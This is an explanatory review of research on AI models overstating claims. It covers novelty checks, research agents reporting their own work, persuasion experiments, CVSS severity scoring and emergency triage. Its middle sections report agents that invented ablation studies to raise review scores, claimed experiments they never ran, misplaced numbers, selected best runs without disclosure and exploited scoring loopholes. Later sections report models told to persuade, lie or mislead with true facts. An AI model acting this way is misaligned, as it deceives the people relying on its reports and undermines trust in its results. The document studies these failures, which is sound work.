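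Novelty is hard to judge partly because most papers mix old and new contributions. ClaimNov therefore splits a proposal into its main claims, usually two or three, and finds the most similar claims in earlier papers. One model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, and another uses these ratings to reach a verdict. When set to reject any proposal with at least one central claim that appeared in earlier work, ClaimNov caught all 380 copies but also rejected 57% of the later-published ideas.

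Human reviewers don't require every claim in a paper to be new, so a published paper can contain a false claim of novelty. Liu and colleagues collected 160 ICLR submissions for which a reviewer had pointed to an earlier paper that made one of the claimed contributions. The conference accepted 62 of them.

The earlier paper was hard to find even on a short list. When the researchers put the paper that the reviewer had named among up to 19 others, ClaimNov ranked it first for only 21% of the submissions, and a simple search for the most similar text did so for 37%. A real search covers millions of papers. The audit covered only AI research in English, and the same model wrote the disguises and made most of the decisions in the checks, so the exact rates may not carry over to other fields or models.

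The models in this audit judged ideas and did not write promotional text. A model asked to stress a paper's novelty often sees only the draft, so it has even less information than these checks had. Models can also make new work sound less new than it is, and Zyskind found that they did so by overstating what earlier papers had established.

Claims of novelty deserve particular suspicion when a model did the research. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI research tasks by agents, which are models that can run code and work through a task in many steps. A model sorted the solutions into categories, and the researchers checked by hand every one it labeled new. Most solutions combined established techniques, and new ones were rare. When agents did depart from standard techniques, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a new approach that worked.

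### What agents report about their own research

An agent that runs its own experiments can exaggerate a paper's claims through its wording or its choice of which evidence to report. Most studies of this ask agents for a good research paper without telling them to make the findings sound impressive.

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, gave a system built on Claude Sonnet 4 a published paper and its code. They asked it to improve on the paper's method and write up the results, then compared the system's papers with the code and data. The papers described patterns that the figures did not show. The system also reported side experiments it had never run, even though its instructions explicitly prohibited this.

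Feedback made the problem worse. During development, language-model reviewers sometimes complained that a paper had too few ablation studies, which change or remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. The system often responded by inventing some, and the review score went up. Telling the system not to invent data or results was not enough. Giving it all the real results in a clear format helped more, but it still invented some. This fits the earlier finding that instructions to match the evidence work best when the model has the full documents.

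Newer agents seem to invent less. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied 135 papers in which nine agents followed up recent scientific work. A model judge had passed only 21 of the papers for integrity. The researchers traced 211 reported results from a sample of the papers back to the agents' files. Of the 53 results that lacked support, 47 were real numbers from the wrong place, although commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication. One paper credited its new method with a competing method's score of 0.9992. Others gave a standard deviation as an average, or a single run's result as the average of several. The remaining 6 numbers were missing from the files, but the agents may have calculated some of them without saving them.

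Errors like these are hard to catch because a search for the number will find it. In the researchers' tests, a check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results. The evidence record in a test of impact should therefore state which experiment each number came from.

However, Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not report whether the wrong numbers made the results look better or worse. If careless copying caused the errors, many would have made the agent's work look worse. The findings therefore show that agents' reports are unreliable, but not that they consistently exaggerate results.

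In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Owen (2026) wrote for the research group Epoch AI, the AI agents tested overstated their results. The agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed and the models had not seen. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

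Reporting only the best run can make an ineffective change look like an improvement. Suppose a change to a training method has no effect, so accuracy still averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between runs. If accuracy is normally distributed, the best of ten runs will score about 71.5% on average. An agent that compares this run with the old method's average of 70% will claim a gain of 1.5 points. Both numbers are accurate, but the claim is false because the agent chose the run after seeing the results, just as researchers sometimes choose a trial's outcome measure after seeing the data.

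### The opposite complaint

Some reviewers complain that agents hedge too much. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to produce a paper worthy of a top conference. An author of each original paper graded the agent's version and rejected it. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6.

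One agent was looking for a way to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent had inflated the certainty of a negative result, and a count of promotional words would miss this kind of overstatement.

David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, called it "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point of obscuring what the agent had done and found. Many of the hedges probably came from how the agents handled criticism. They sent their drafts to model reviewers, whose objections included several that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to run better experiments.

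The system that Miyai and colleagues built had responded to similar criticism by inventing evidence. Adding caveats is more honest, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs that the final papers hid or misrepresented results. Their agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught each error. The difference between the two systems may reflect newer models, but their instructions and tools also differed. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

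These complaints are compatible, because an agent can qualify dozens of minor points while overstating its main conclusion. Liao and colleagues found something similar with GPT-6-astra, which made many warranted corrections to authors' claims but also added many redundant qualifications. A rater who scored only a paper's general tone could let the unnecessary hedges cancel out an inflated conclusion, which is another reason to score each claim separately.

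### Models' claims about their own code

Models also make claims about their work when they answer ordinary requests for code. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write code that predicts risk and to explain their approach. The requests concerned child welfare, healthcare and job training, and none asked for impact.

Each task contained a trap. A child-welfare hotline, for example, needs to know how much risk a child faces if nobody intervenes. But its records include families who received help, which may have reduced the risk. Code that learns from all the records will therefore underestimate the risk to some of the children who most need help. One accepted solution is to learn only from cases where nobody intervened.

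The researchers called a response misleading if it claimed to predict the right quantity when its code did not, or if it made that claim while describing its code inaccurately. They tested an initial set of six models in August 2026 and a frontier set of five newer ones in September. Some prompts gave no hint of the trap, while others, called context prompts, explained in plain language how past decisions had affected the records.

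| Prompt | Misleading responses, initial set | Misleading responses, frontier set |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 20 of 529 (3.8%) | 5 of 450 (1.1%) |
| Context | 131 of 1,619 (8.1%) | 2 of 1,350 (0.15%) |

Most of the large improvement with the context prompts came from better code. The frontier models wrote suitable code in 1,345 of those 1,350 responses, so they had almost nothing to misrepresent. In the initial set, 129 of the 131 misleading responses had unsuitable code.

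The prompts without a hint give a fairer test of honesty because both sets of models often wrote unsuitable code, 493 times in the initial set and 296 times in the frontier set. At most 4.1% of these responses were misleading in the initial set and 1.7% in the frontier set, which assumes that every misleading response contained unsuitable code. The newer models therefore seem less likely to claim success when their code is wrong, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the frontier set gave only five misleading responses.

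Frontier models' responses often mentioned the problem without fixing it. For the child-welfare task without a hint, 86 of 150 responses mentioned that past decisions had affected the records but still used unsuitable code. Of those 86, 63 included a warning that the code did not predict what would happen without intervention. Someone who runs the code without reading that warning will not know that they shouldn't rely on the predictions.

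Zhang and Coston also found a less obvious kind of overconfidence, in which models usually left out the assumptions behind their analysis. Even suitable code gives the right answer only if certain assumptions hold, such as that the records include everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome. When the prompt told the models which procedure to use, almost all of them followed it correctly. But only 2.4% of the suitable responses from the initial set, and 21.1% of those from the frontier set, named any of the procedure's assumptions.

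## Experiments that instruct models to persuade

The tests described so far mostly asked models for a summary, an abstract, a research paper or some code. Persuasion researchers instead tell models outright to change someone's mind. Their experiments mainly measured how far people's opinions moved, and those that checked the models' claims scored them for accuracy, not exaggeration.

### 707 political positions

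The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, involved 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of 707 political positions, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Most of them then discussed the position by text with one of 19 models and rated their agreement again. The models had instructions to persuade participants without revealing this goal. A control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or phones. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings.

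The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each persuasive conversation. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, which is close to a pure request for impact. The other seven each recommended a strategy.

| Prompt | Recommended strategy | Effect compared with the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Give facts and evidence, especially ones the person is unlikely to know | +2.29 points |
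| Mixed | Combine any of the other strategies | +1.37 points |
| Debate | Pile up different arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 points |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 points |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | −0.02 points |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's own values | −0.78 points |
| Deep canvassing | Listen first and argue later | −1.53 points |

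The basic prompt moved opinion by 8.34 points and the information prompt by 10.60, or 27% more. The information prompt looks like an instruction to be responsible, since it directed the model to cite specific studies and to build a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals". It contained no instruction to exaggerate, but also no explicit requirement to be accurate.

### More claims, and more of them wrong

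The researchers had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in total. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did.

Two professional fact-checkers repeated the model's fact-checking on 198 messages. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84 for accuracy and 0.87 for the number of claims. These correlations are high, but they do not show whether the model was consistently stricter or more lenient than the people. All 198 messages also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check included none from the models whose accuracy fell most.

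The information prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims with the information prompt | Accurate claims with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The proposed explanation is that models persuade by supplying a lot of information, and that much of the extra information is wrong. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. If the numbers were exactly 25 and 10, the information prompt would about double the number of accurate claims, from 7.8 to 15.5, and quadruple the number of inaccurate ones, from 2.2 to 9.5. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

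It is less clear why the share of accurate claims also fell. A model that has to produce 25 facts about one policy may run out of well-documented ones. Some of the drop could also come from the fact-checking. The prompt asked for facts that people were unlikely to know, and an automated checker may have trouble confirming true but obscure facts.

Accuracy also fell as persuasion rose when the researchers compared model versions and changed how replies were chosen. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When a separate model selected the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates, open models became 2.3 points more persuasive and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. In the conversations that the researchers predicted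 would be most persuasive, models made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition.

The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't inevitable, however. Training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without significantly changing how persuasive they were.

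The main weakness of this experiment as evidence about requests for impact is that it did not compare persuasive prompts with requests for a neutral account. The 78% figure for GPT-4o comes from other persuasive prompts, and the control group did not discuss politics. The drop to 62% therefore shows the effect of instructing a model already prompted to persuade to use more information. The accuracy lost when a user asks for persuasion instead of a neutral account could be more or less than 16 percentage points.

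These accuracy figures also come from conversations, in which a model can add claims over several turns, but people who ask for impact usually want a document. A single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, compared with about 9 for a conversation.

### Whether false claims persuade better

The researchers warn that the false claims may have made the models more persuasive, or may have been a by-product of making so many claims. Their results fit both explanations equally well.

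They found some evidence for the by-product explanation. In one condition, they told Llama 3.1 405B it could fabricate evidence whenever a falsehood would be more persuasive than the truth. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt, while persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which was not a significant change. This is a weak test, because permission to lie barely changed how often the model said something false. Across all conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims.

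If false claims are a by-product, a user who wants impact doesn't need them. Replacing each one with a true claim should make the text at most slightly less persuasive, provided that enough relevant true claims exist. Enough probably exist for a well-studied policy, but a model that has to fill a page about a single trial of an insomnia capsule may run out of them.

### Accuracy in newer models

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a similar design with several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. They compared the models with human persuaders, among them 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. In the experiments on political opinions, the researchers gave every model the information strategy that had worked best before. The models moved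 opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy and found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. All the models had been told to persuade with information, so that instruction evidently doesn't force a model to be less accurate than a person doing the same job. But the study can't show whether the instruction still makes newer models less accurate, because that would require a second group of conversations with a different prompt.

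The results support the idea that the number of claims matters more than their truth. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own, the number fell to about 12, and the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Because the messages were also shorter and slower, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of claims.

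Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Thirteen groups is a small sample, but accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally strongly associated with persuasion.

Participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A user who judges a persuasive draft by how informative it feels will therefore get little warning that some of the information is wrong.

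### Adding a truth requirement

A user who wants both impact and honesty might ask for both. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and to rate their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75. Each person then discussed the theory with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue either for or against it.

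In two of the three experiments, the researchers allowed GPT-4o in the prompt to lie and invent evidence. One of these used a version whose safeguards they had removed by further training, and the other used the standard version. The remaining experiment also used the standard version, but the researchers told it in the prompt to persuade "without lying or inventing evidence" and to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A different model with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100.

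| Version of GPT-4o | Accuracy when arguing for | Change in belief | Accuracy when arguing against | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | 70 | +13.7 | 79 | −12.1 |
| Standard, lying allowed | 77 | +11.9 | 89 | −12.9 |
| Standard, truth required | 90 | +4.8 | 91 | −11.2 |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them, and the standard safeguards made no significant difference. When the model had to be truthful, its arguments for the theories became almost as accurate as its arguments against them but lost more than half of their effect, while its arguments against them stayed about as persuasive.

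The requirement reduced persuasion mainly where the evidence was weak, which is good news for users who ask for impact in good faith. But the result only partly supports the idea that honesty doesn't reduce persuasion when the evidence is strong, because the standard model's arguments against the theories already scored 89, so there was little inaccuracy for the requirement to remove.

Part of the lost effect came from the model changing sides. With the truth requirement, it tried to argue for the theory in only 85% of the conversations assigned to that side. When Costello and colleagues read 60 of the others, they found that the model often began by supporting the theory and then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. If belief rose by $x$ points when the model did what it was told, then

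$$0.854x - 0.146 \times 14.4 \approx 4.8$$

which gives an $x$ of about 8. The paper describes the effect in these compliant conversations as 67% smaller than in the experiment with the standard model. But 8 points is about two-thirds of 11.9, so 67% appears to be the share of the effect that remained, not the share that disappeared. On this reading, a model that obeyed both instructions could still raise belief in a conspiracy theory considerably.

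The model could persuade people with accurate claims because true statements can mislead. Even when it was not required to tell the truth, most of what it said in favour of the theories was accurate. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, in which the model could stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place two true statements side by side so that they implied a false conclusion.

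The size of the truth requirement's effect is uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned people to hear arguments for or against a theory, but they tested prompts with and without the requirement in separate experiments, on different groups of people. They also compared prompts that allowed lies with prompts that forbade them. Most users who ask for impact do neither, so adding a truth requirement to an ordinary request would probably have a smaller effect.

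Still, the requirement clearly raised accuracy, whereas in tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, telling models to avoid inaccuracies led them to draw broader conclusions in their summaries. The two results are compatible because inventing a document plainly breaks an instruction not to invent evidence, while a broad conclusion may not look inaccurate. A truth requirement may work better against fabrication than against exaggeration.

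### Conviction

A persuader can also sound more certain instead of adding claims. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their main experiment, people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had two answers, and the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

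| Answer the persuader promoted | Chosen with Claude | Chosen with a human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong one | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Some people would have chosen the promoted answer anyway, so the differences between Claude and the human persuaders are more informative than the percentages. Claude was clearly more persuasive than the humans, especially when promoting wrong answers, though its advantage shrank as people answered more questions. An analysis of the messages suggested that Claude may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction.

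Claude's confidence may have been well calibrated when it promoted the right answer, but it overstated its certainty when it confidently promoted the wrong one, because the researchers had told it to mislead. The study also compared Claude with people, not with Claude's own neutral answers, so it can't show that the instruction to persuade made the model sound more certain than usual.

Later experiments with newer models suggest the opposite. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models used fewer maximizers, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and fewer boosters, such as "very", than human persuaders did. The models also used fewer hedges, which could make them sound more certain, but adjusting for all three kinds of word did not reduce their persuasive advantage.

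The difference may come from the task. Tone may matter more in a quiz question with two answers because there is little to discuss, while a debate about immigration or housing leaves room for dozens of facts. The prompts may also have mattered, because an instruction to persuade with information discourages emphatic language. Either way, expressed conviction is not a reliable sign that a model is trying to persuade, since a count of emphatic words would have flagged the debaters more often than the models.

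### Why "less accurate" does not mean "inflated"

None of these studies measured inflation directly, and a fall in accuracy is a poor substitute. Suppose a council is considering a speed limit of 20 miles per hour. A nearby town introduced one in 2021, and road injuries there fell from 50 to 40 over the next year. Two other towns did the same and saw no change. Nobody has compared any of them with towns that kept the old limit. In this invented case, a model arguing for the new limit might write any of these sentences:

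| Sentence | Accuracy | Strength compared with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "After one town lowered its limit in 2019, injuries fell by a fifth." | Wrong year | Not inflated |
| "Injuries in one town fell by a tenth." | Wrong number | Understated |
| "Injuries in one town fell by half." | Wrong number | Inflated size |
| "The new limit cut injuries in one town by a fifth." | Right number, but unproven cause | Inflated certainty |
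| "Injuries in one town fell by a fifth after it lowered the limit." | Correct | Not inflated, but misleading without the other two towns |

A fact-checker should mark down the first three sentences, though only one of them exaggerates. The fourth might pass because its number is right and a search would confirm it. The fifth should get full marks, but a reader who sees only that sentence will expect too much from the policy.

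The drop from 78% to 62% for GPT-4o could therefore include wrong dates, misattributed studies and even understatements. The errors probably favour the side the model was arguing for, since such errors make its case more persuasive. But the published figures don't give the direction of the errors, because a single score from 0 to 100 can't record it. The cut-off at 50 also means that a mildly exaggerated claim that scores 60 counts as accurate.

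The conspiracy experiments show the opposite problem. With the truth requirement, claims for and against the theories had almost the same accuracy scores, at 90 and 91. The two sides were not equally well calibrated, though, because one was leading people towards theories that mostly have little evidence behind them. That side inflated the overall conclusion, which a claim-by-claim accuracy score does not assess.

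A political position such as "The UK should lower immigration" depends partly on values, so evidence alone can't determine how strongly it should be stated, as it can for "the capsule lengthens sleep." In conversations about political positions, researchers could measure overstatement only in the supporting facts.

### What recoding the conversations would add

Researchers could answer some of these questions by rating the strength of claims in existing conversations. The conspiracy conversations are the best candidates because Costello and colleagues have made all of them available to browse online. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts from their study of 707 political positions. Their reasons for withholding the rest include privacy and the risk that other people could use the conversations to train more persuasive models.

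The three conspiracy experiments produced 95,705 factual claims, so raters would need a sample. They could take 50 conversations for each side in each experiment and pick ten claims from each conversation, or 3,000 claims in total. They would then work out each claim's signed error in certainty, severity and novelty.

The most useful result would be how the truth requirement affected these errors. If the average error in favour of the theories fell to around zero, the requirement removed exaggeration as well as falsehood. If accuracy rose but the errors stayed positive, the model had stopped inventing things but was still exaggerating. It might also have replaced "documents prove a cover-up" with "this raises serious questions", a weaker claim that can leave much the same impression, and only ratings of whole conversations would detect that.

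Recoding could also show whether inflated claims persuade better than well-calibrated ones, at least as a correlation. Evidence that accurate and inaccurate claims are about equally persuasive doesn't settle this, because a claim can be inflated or modest whether or not it is accurate.

These conversations have no neutral baseline, because the model always argued for one side. Researchers could easily add one by asking a model to explain the evidence about the same theories without taking a side. Costello and colleagues did something similar to study refusals, generating replies for and against each theory that participants had described, under the prompts from all three experiments. Comparing those replies would show how the truth requirement changed the strength of claims about the same theory, without differences between the experiments' participants affecting the comparison. But GPT-4o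 is more than two years old, so studying current models would require generating new replies with the same prompts.

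## Severity ratings checked against expert labels

If experts have rated the same cases on the same scale, severity ratings show whether a model rates severity too high or too low, which accuracy scores do not. Software companies rate severity when deciding which security flaws to fix first, and hospitals do so when deciding which patients to see first.

### How CVSS turns answers into a score

Many companies rate security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. Assessors answer eight questions, each with a fixed set of defined answers, and a formula calculates the score from their answers.

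Suppose a flaw in an online shop lets a logged-in customer see another customer's order numbers, provided the other customer clicks on a specially made link. Under version 3 of CVSS, an assessor would answer like this:

| Question | Answer for the shop | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker strike from? (AV) | Over the internet | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? (AC) | Low complexity | 0.77 |
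| What access does the attacker need first? (PR) | An ordinary account | 0.62 |
| Must someone else do something? (UI) | Yes, click on a link | 0.62 |
| Does the attack reach anything outside the flawed software's authority? (Scope) | No | – |
| How much secret information leaks? (C) | A little | 0.22 |
| How much can the attacker alter? (I) | Nothing | 0 |
| How much can the attacker shut down? (A) | Nothing | 0 |

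When Scope is "no" and the flaw does some harm, the formula is

$$\text{score} = 6.42\,\bigl[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\bigr] + 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

with the result rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The first part measures the harm and the second how easy the attack is. For the shop, they come to 1.41 and 2.07, so the score is 3.5. Scores up to 3.9 count as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical. If Scope is "yes", a steeper formula applies.

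The CVSS formula is fixed, so a wrong score must come from a wrong answer or bad arithmetic. This makes CVSS unusually useful for studying overstatement, because researchers can trace an inflated score to the answer that caused it.

### Eight models and 240 bug reports

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws and usually pay more for severe ones. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested whether models could score such reports. They took 240 reports from the bounty platform Huntr, where the company and the reporter had agreed on all eight answers. They asked eight models for scores, using up to four prompts per model: a plain request, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, one with a worked example, and one with both.

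Before further training, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B did best, each choosing the correct level for 49.58% of the reports with one of the prompts. Always answering "Medium" would have been right 39.17% of the time. With 240 reports, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the best models clearly beat this rule, but not by much. Further training on other reports raised one small model's accuracy to 56.25%, but Feng and colleagues chose the training settings by checking them on the same 240 reports, which inflates the result.

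Most of the errors were overestimates. Depending on the model and prompt, scores were too high for 45.4% to 91.0% of the reports and too low for 7.2% to 47.9%. The paper's summary that models overestimate "far more often than they underestimate" doesn't fit every combination of model and prompt, because the one that underestimated 47.9% of the reports can have overestimated at most 52.1%. These rates count an error of 0.1 points the same as an error of 5, but in every combination at least 14.6% of the scores were off by more than three points.

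The models almost never rated minor flaws as minor. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 reports that experts had labelled Low. Seven of the eight models rated too many reports High.

This could be partly because the models avoid the ends of the scale. Qwen2.5-7B rated only 2 reports Critical when 43 were, which understates severity. Feng and colleagues suggest another explanation, that one plausible route to serious harm justifies a high score, while a low score requires confidence that no such route exists, which reports rarely establish. A reporter has little reason to mention checking for, say, password theft and ruling it out.

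### Three ways to read a report too severely

To find out what went wrong, the researchers examined four reports in depth, compared the models' reasons with the agreed answers, and asked follow-up questions. They found three recurring errors.

Models rated possible harm as actual harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, for instance to plant a login key. The agreed answer was that the flaw leaked no secret information, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the leak as high. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, overwriting files would let an attacker run programs and so read data.

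Models also took large harm as a sign that the attack had crossed a security boundary. In one example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. The correct answer for Scope, which records whether the attack crossed a boundary, is still "no" because Word and the files are under the same authority. All the models in the main test answered "yes". A newer model answered correctly, though it may have memorized the example from the specification.

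Models also filled gaps in reports with the worst case. They often noted that a report was incomplete and then rated the vulnerability as more severe, which GPT-4o described as conservative. This error is less clear-cut than the others because, although CVSS generally treats missing information as unknown, its user guide recommends assuming a "reasonable worst case" for code libraries, since their developers can't know how other programs will use them.

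The errors add up quickly. Suppose the report on the online shop contains the three features in this table, and a model misreads them one after another:

| What the report contains | What the model concludes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate description | The correct answers | 3.5 (Low) |
| "An attacker could use an order number to trick the help desk into handing over the whole account" | A lot of secret information leaks | 5.7 (Medium) |
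| "This affects all two million customers" | The attack crosses a security boundary | 6.8 (Medium) |
| No mention that the victim must click on a link | The victim doesn't have to do anything | 7.7 (High) |

None of the sentences is false, and nobody asked the model to exaggerate. The final score is still more than twice the correct one.

Four reports are too few to show how often each error occurs, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. The errors would explain why scores tend to be too high, but Feng and colleagues did not count them across the 240 reports.

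Some scores were wrong because the models miscalculated them. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B both gave 9.8 for a set of answers whose correct score is 10.0. Software can prevent this error by calculating the score from the model's answers.

### The e-mail report

Another report described a website that didn't ask for a password when someone changed an account's e-mail address. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account, although the reporter hadn't claimed that a takeover was possible. It rated the leak of information and the attacker's ability to alter data as high, and scored the flaw 6.1.

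The researchers then had a model reorganise the report into fields for what the attacker could do, what the reporter's test had shown, what the reporter said might follow, and what the report left unknown. They told the scoring model not to score the field on what might follow. Given this version, Claude Opus 5.5 rated both kinds of harm as low and gave a score of 4.2, though it still mentioned a possible takeover.

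Whether 6.1 was an overstatement depends on which experts are right. The National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, scored the flaw 3.5. The company and the reporter had agreed on a score of 8.1 on Huntr because they counted the takeover.

| Version of the report | Score | Error against the database (3.5) | Error against Huntr (8.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 | +2.6 | −2.0 |
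| Reorganised | 4.2 | +0.7 | −3.9 |

The main test used Huntr's scores as the correct answers. By that standard, the model understated the flaw's severity when it read the original report, and reorganising the report made the error worse.

Both positions are reasonable. Changing an e-mail address and then resetting the password is a well-known way to steal an account, so the takeover is plausible. But if assessors include everything an attacker might do next, almost any flaw can be rated severe. Counting too little is also a mistake. Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, scored a reorganised version of the file-overwriting report. It counted only the harmless file created in the reporter's test and gave the flaw 4.0, compared with 7.5 from the stronger model.

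The scores were also sensitive to small changes in wording. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a score of 2.4 to an earlier reorganised version of the e-mail report, which stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover. That one added remark lowered the score by 1.8 points, almost as much as the whole reorganisation did.

Huntr's scores may already be inflated, like the spun abstracts that models summarise, because reporters earn more for severe flaws and took part in agreeing the scores. If so, models overstate severity more than the figures of 45% to 91% suggest. But of the four reports that the researchers reorganised, Huntr scored two higher than the database did and one lower, so it isn't clear that Huntr's scores are generally too high.

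The eight models in the main test are also old, and much stronger ones now exist. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because the stronger models in their test were no more accurate than GPT-4o, but that is weak evidence because the models all come from a short period. The newer Claude models scored only four reports, although the takeover reasoning in the e-mail case shows that a recent model can still build a chain of harm that isn't in the report. A more capable model may even be better at this.

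The researchers in this study asked the models for a score, not for impact. Any pressure to exaggerate came from the reports, which were written by people who are paid more for severe flaws. The results therefore show how models respond to someone else's persuasive writing, which is relevant to a user who pastes in an alarming draft and asks for an assessment.

### How models rate urgency in medicine

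Emergency departments sort patients by urgency, a process called triage. Many use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need immediate life-saving care to 5 for those who can safely wait. Over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent than they are, and under-triage means the reverse.

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital and compared their ratings with those of the doctors on duty. On average, all seven rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did, by 0.15 levels (GPT-5 in its Instant mode) to 0.74 levels (Grok). The doctors rated patients on arrival, and the comparison does not take into account what happened to the patients afterwards. Some records also lacked vital signs that the doctors could have checked.

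The researchers also asked the models which patients needed a hospital bed, and not all the models overstated the need. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the doctors admitted. Qwen wrongly admitted far more patients than it wrongly sent home. A model can rate patients as slightly too urgent and still send most of the seriously ill ones home, so one measure of severity doesn't establish that a model is cautious.

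Models also rate the same patients differently. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, which covered 1,505 children, Grok 3 over-triaged 36.3%. Its average error was 0.58 levels, compared with 0.25 for ChatGPT 4o and 0.49 for the nurses. The nurses, by contrast, rated 411 children as less urgent than the doctor did and only 295 as more urgent.

The result that attracted the most attention in 2026 came from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for the public, 60 written cases in 16 variations each. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the assistant over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases and under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. These cases sit at the two ends of the urgency scale, so any error had to be towards the middle. The figures therefore suggest that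 the assistant avoided extreme ratings rather than overstating urgency in general.

The test format may have caused some of the under-triage. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the researchers made the assistant pick one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions, some of which a real patient could have answered.

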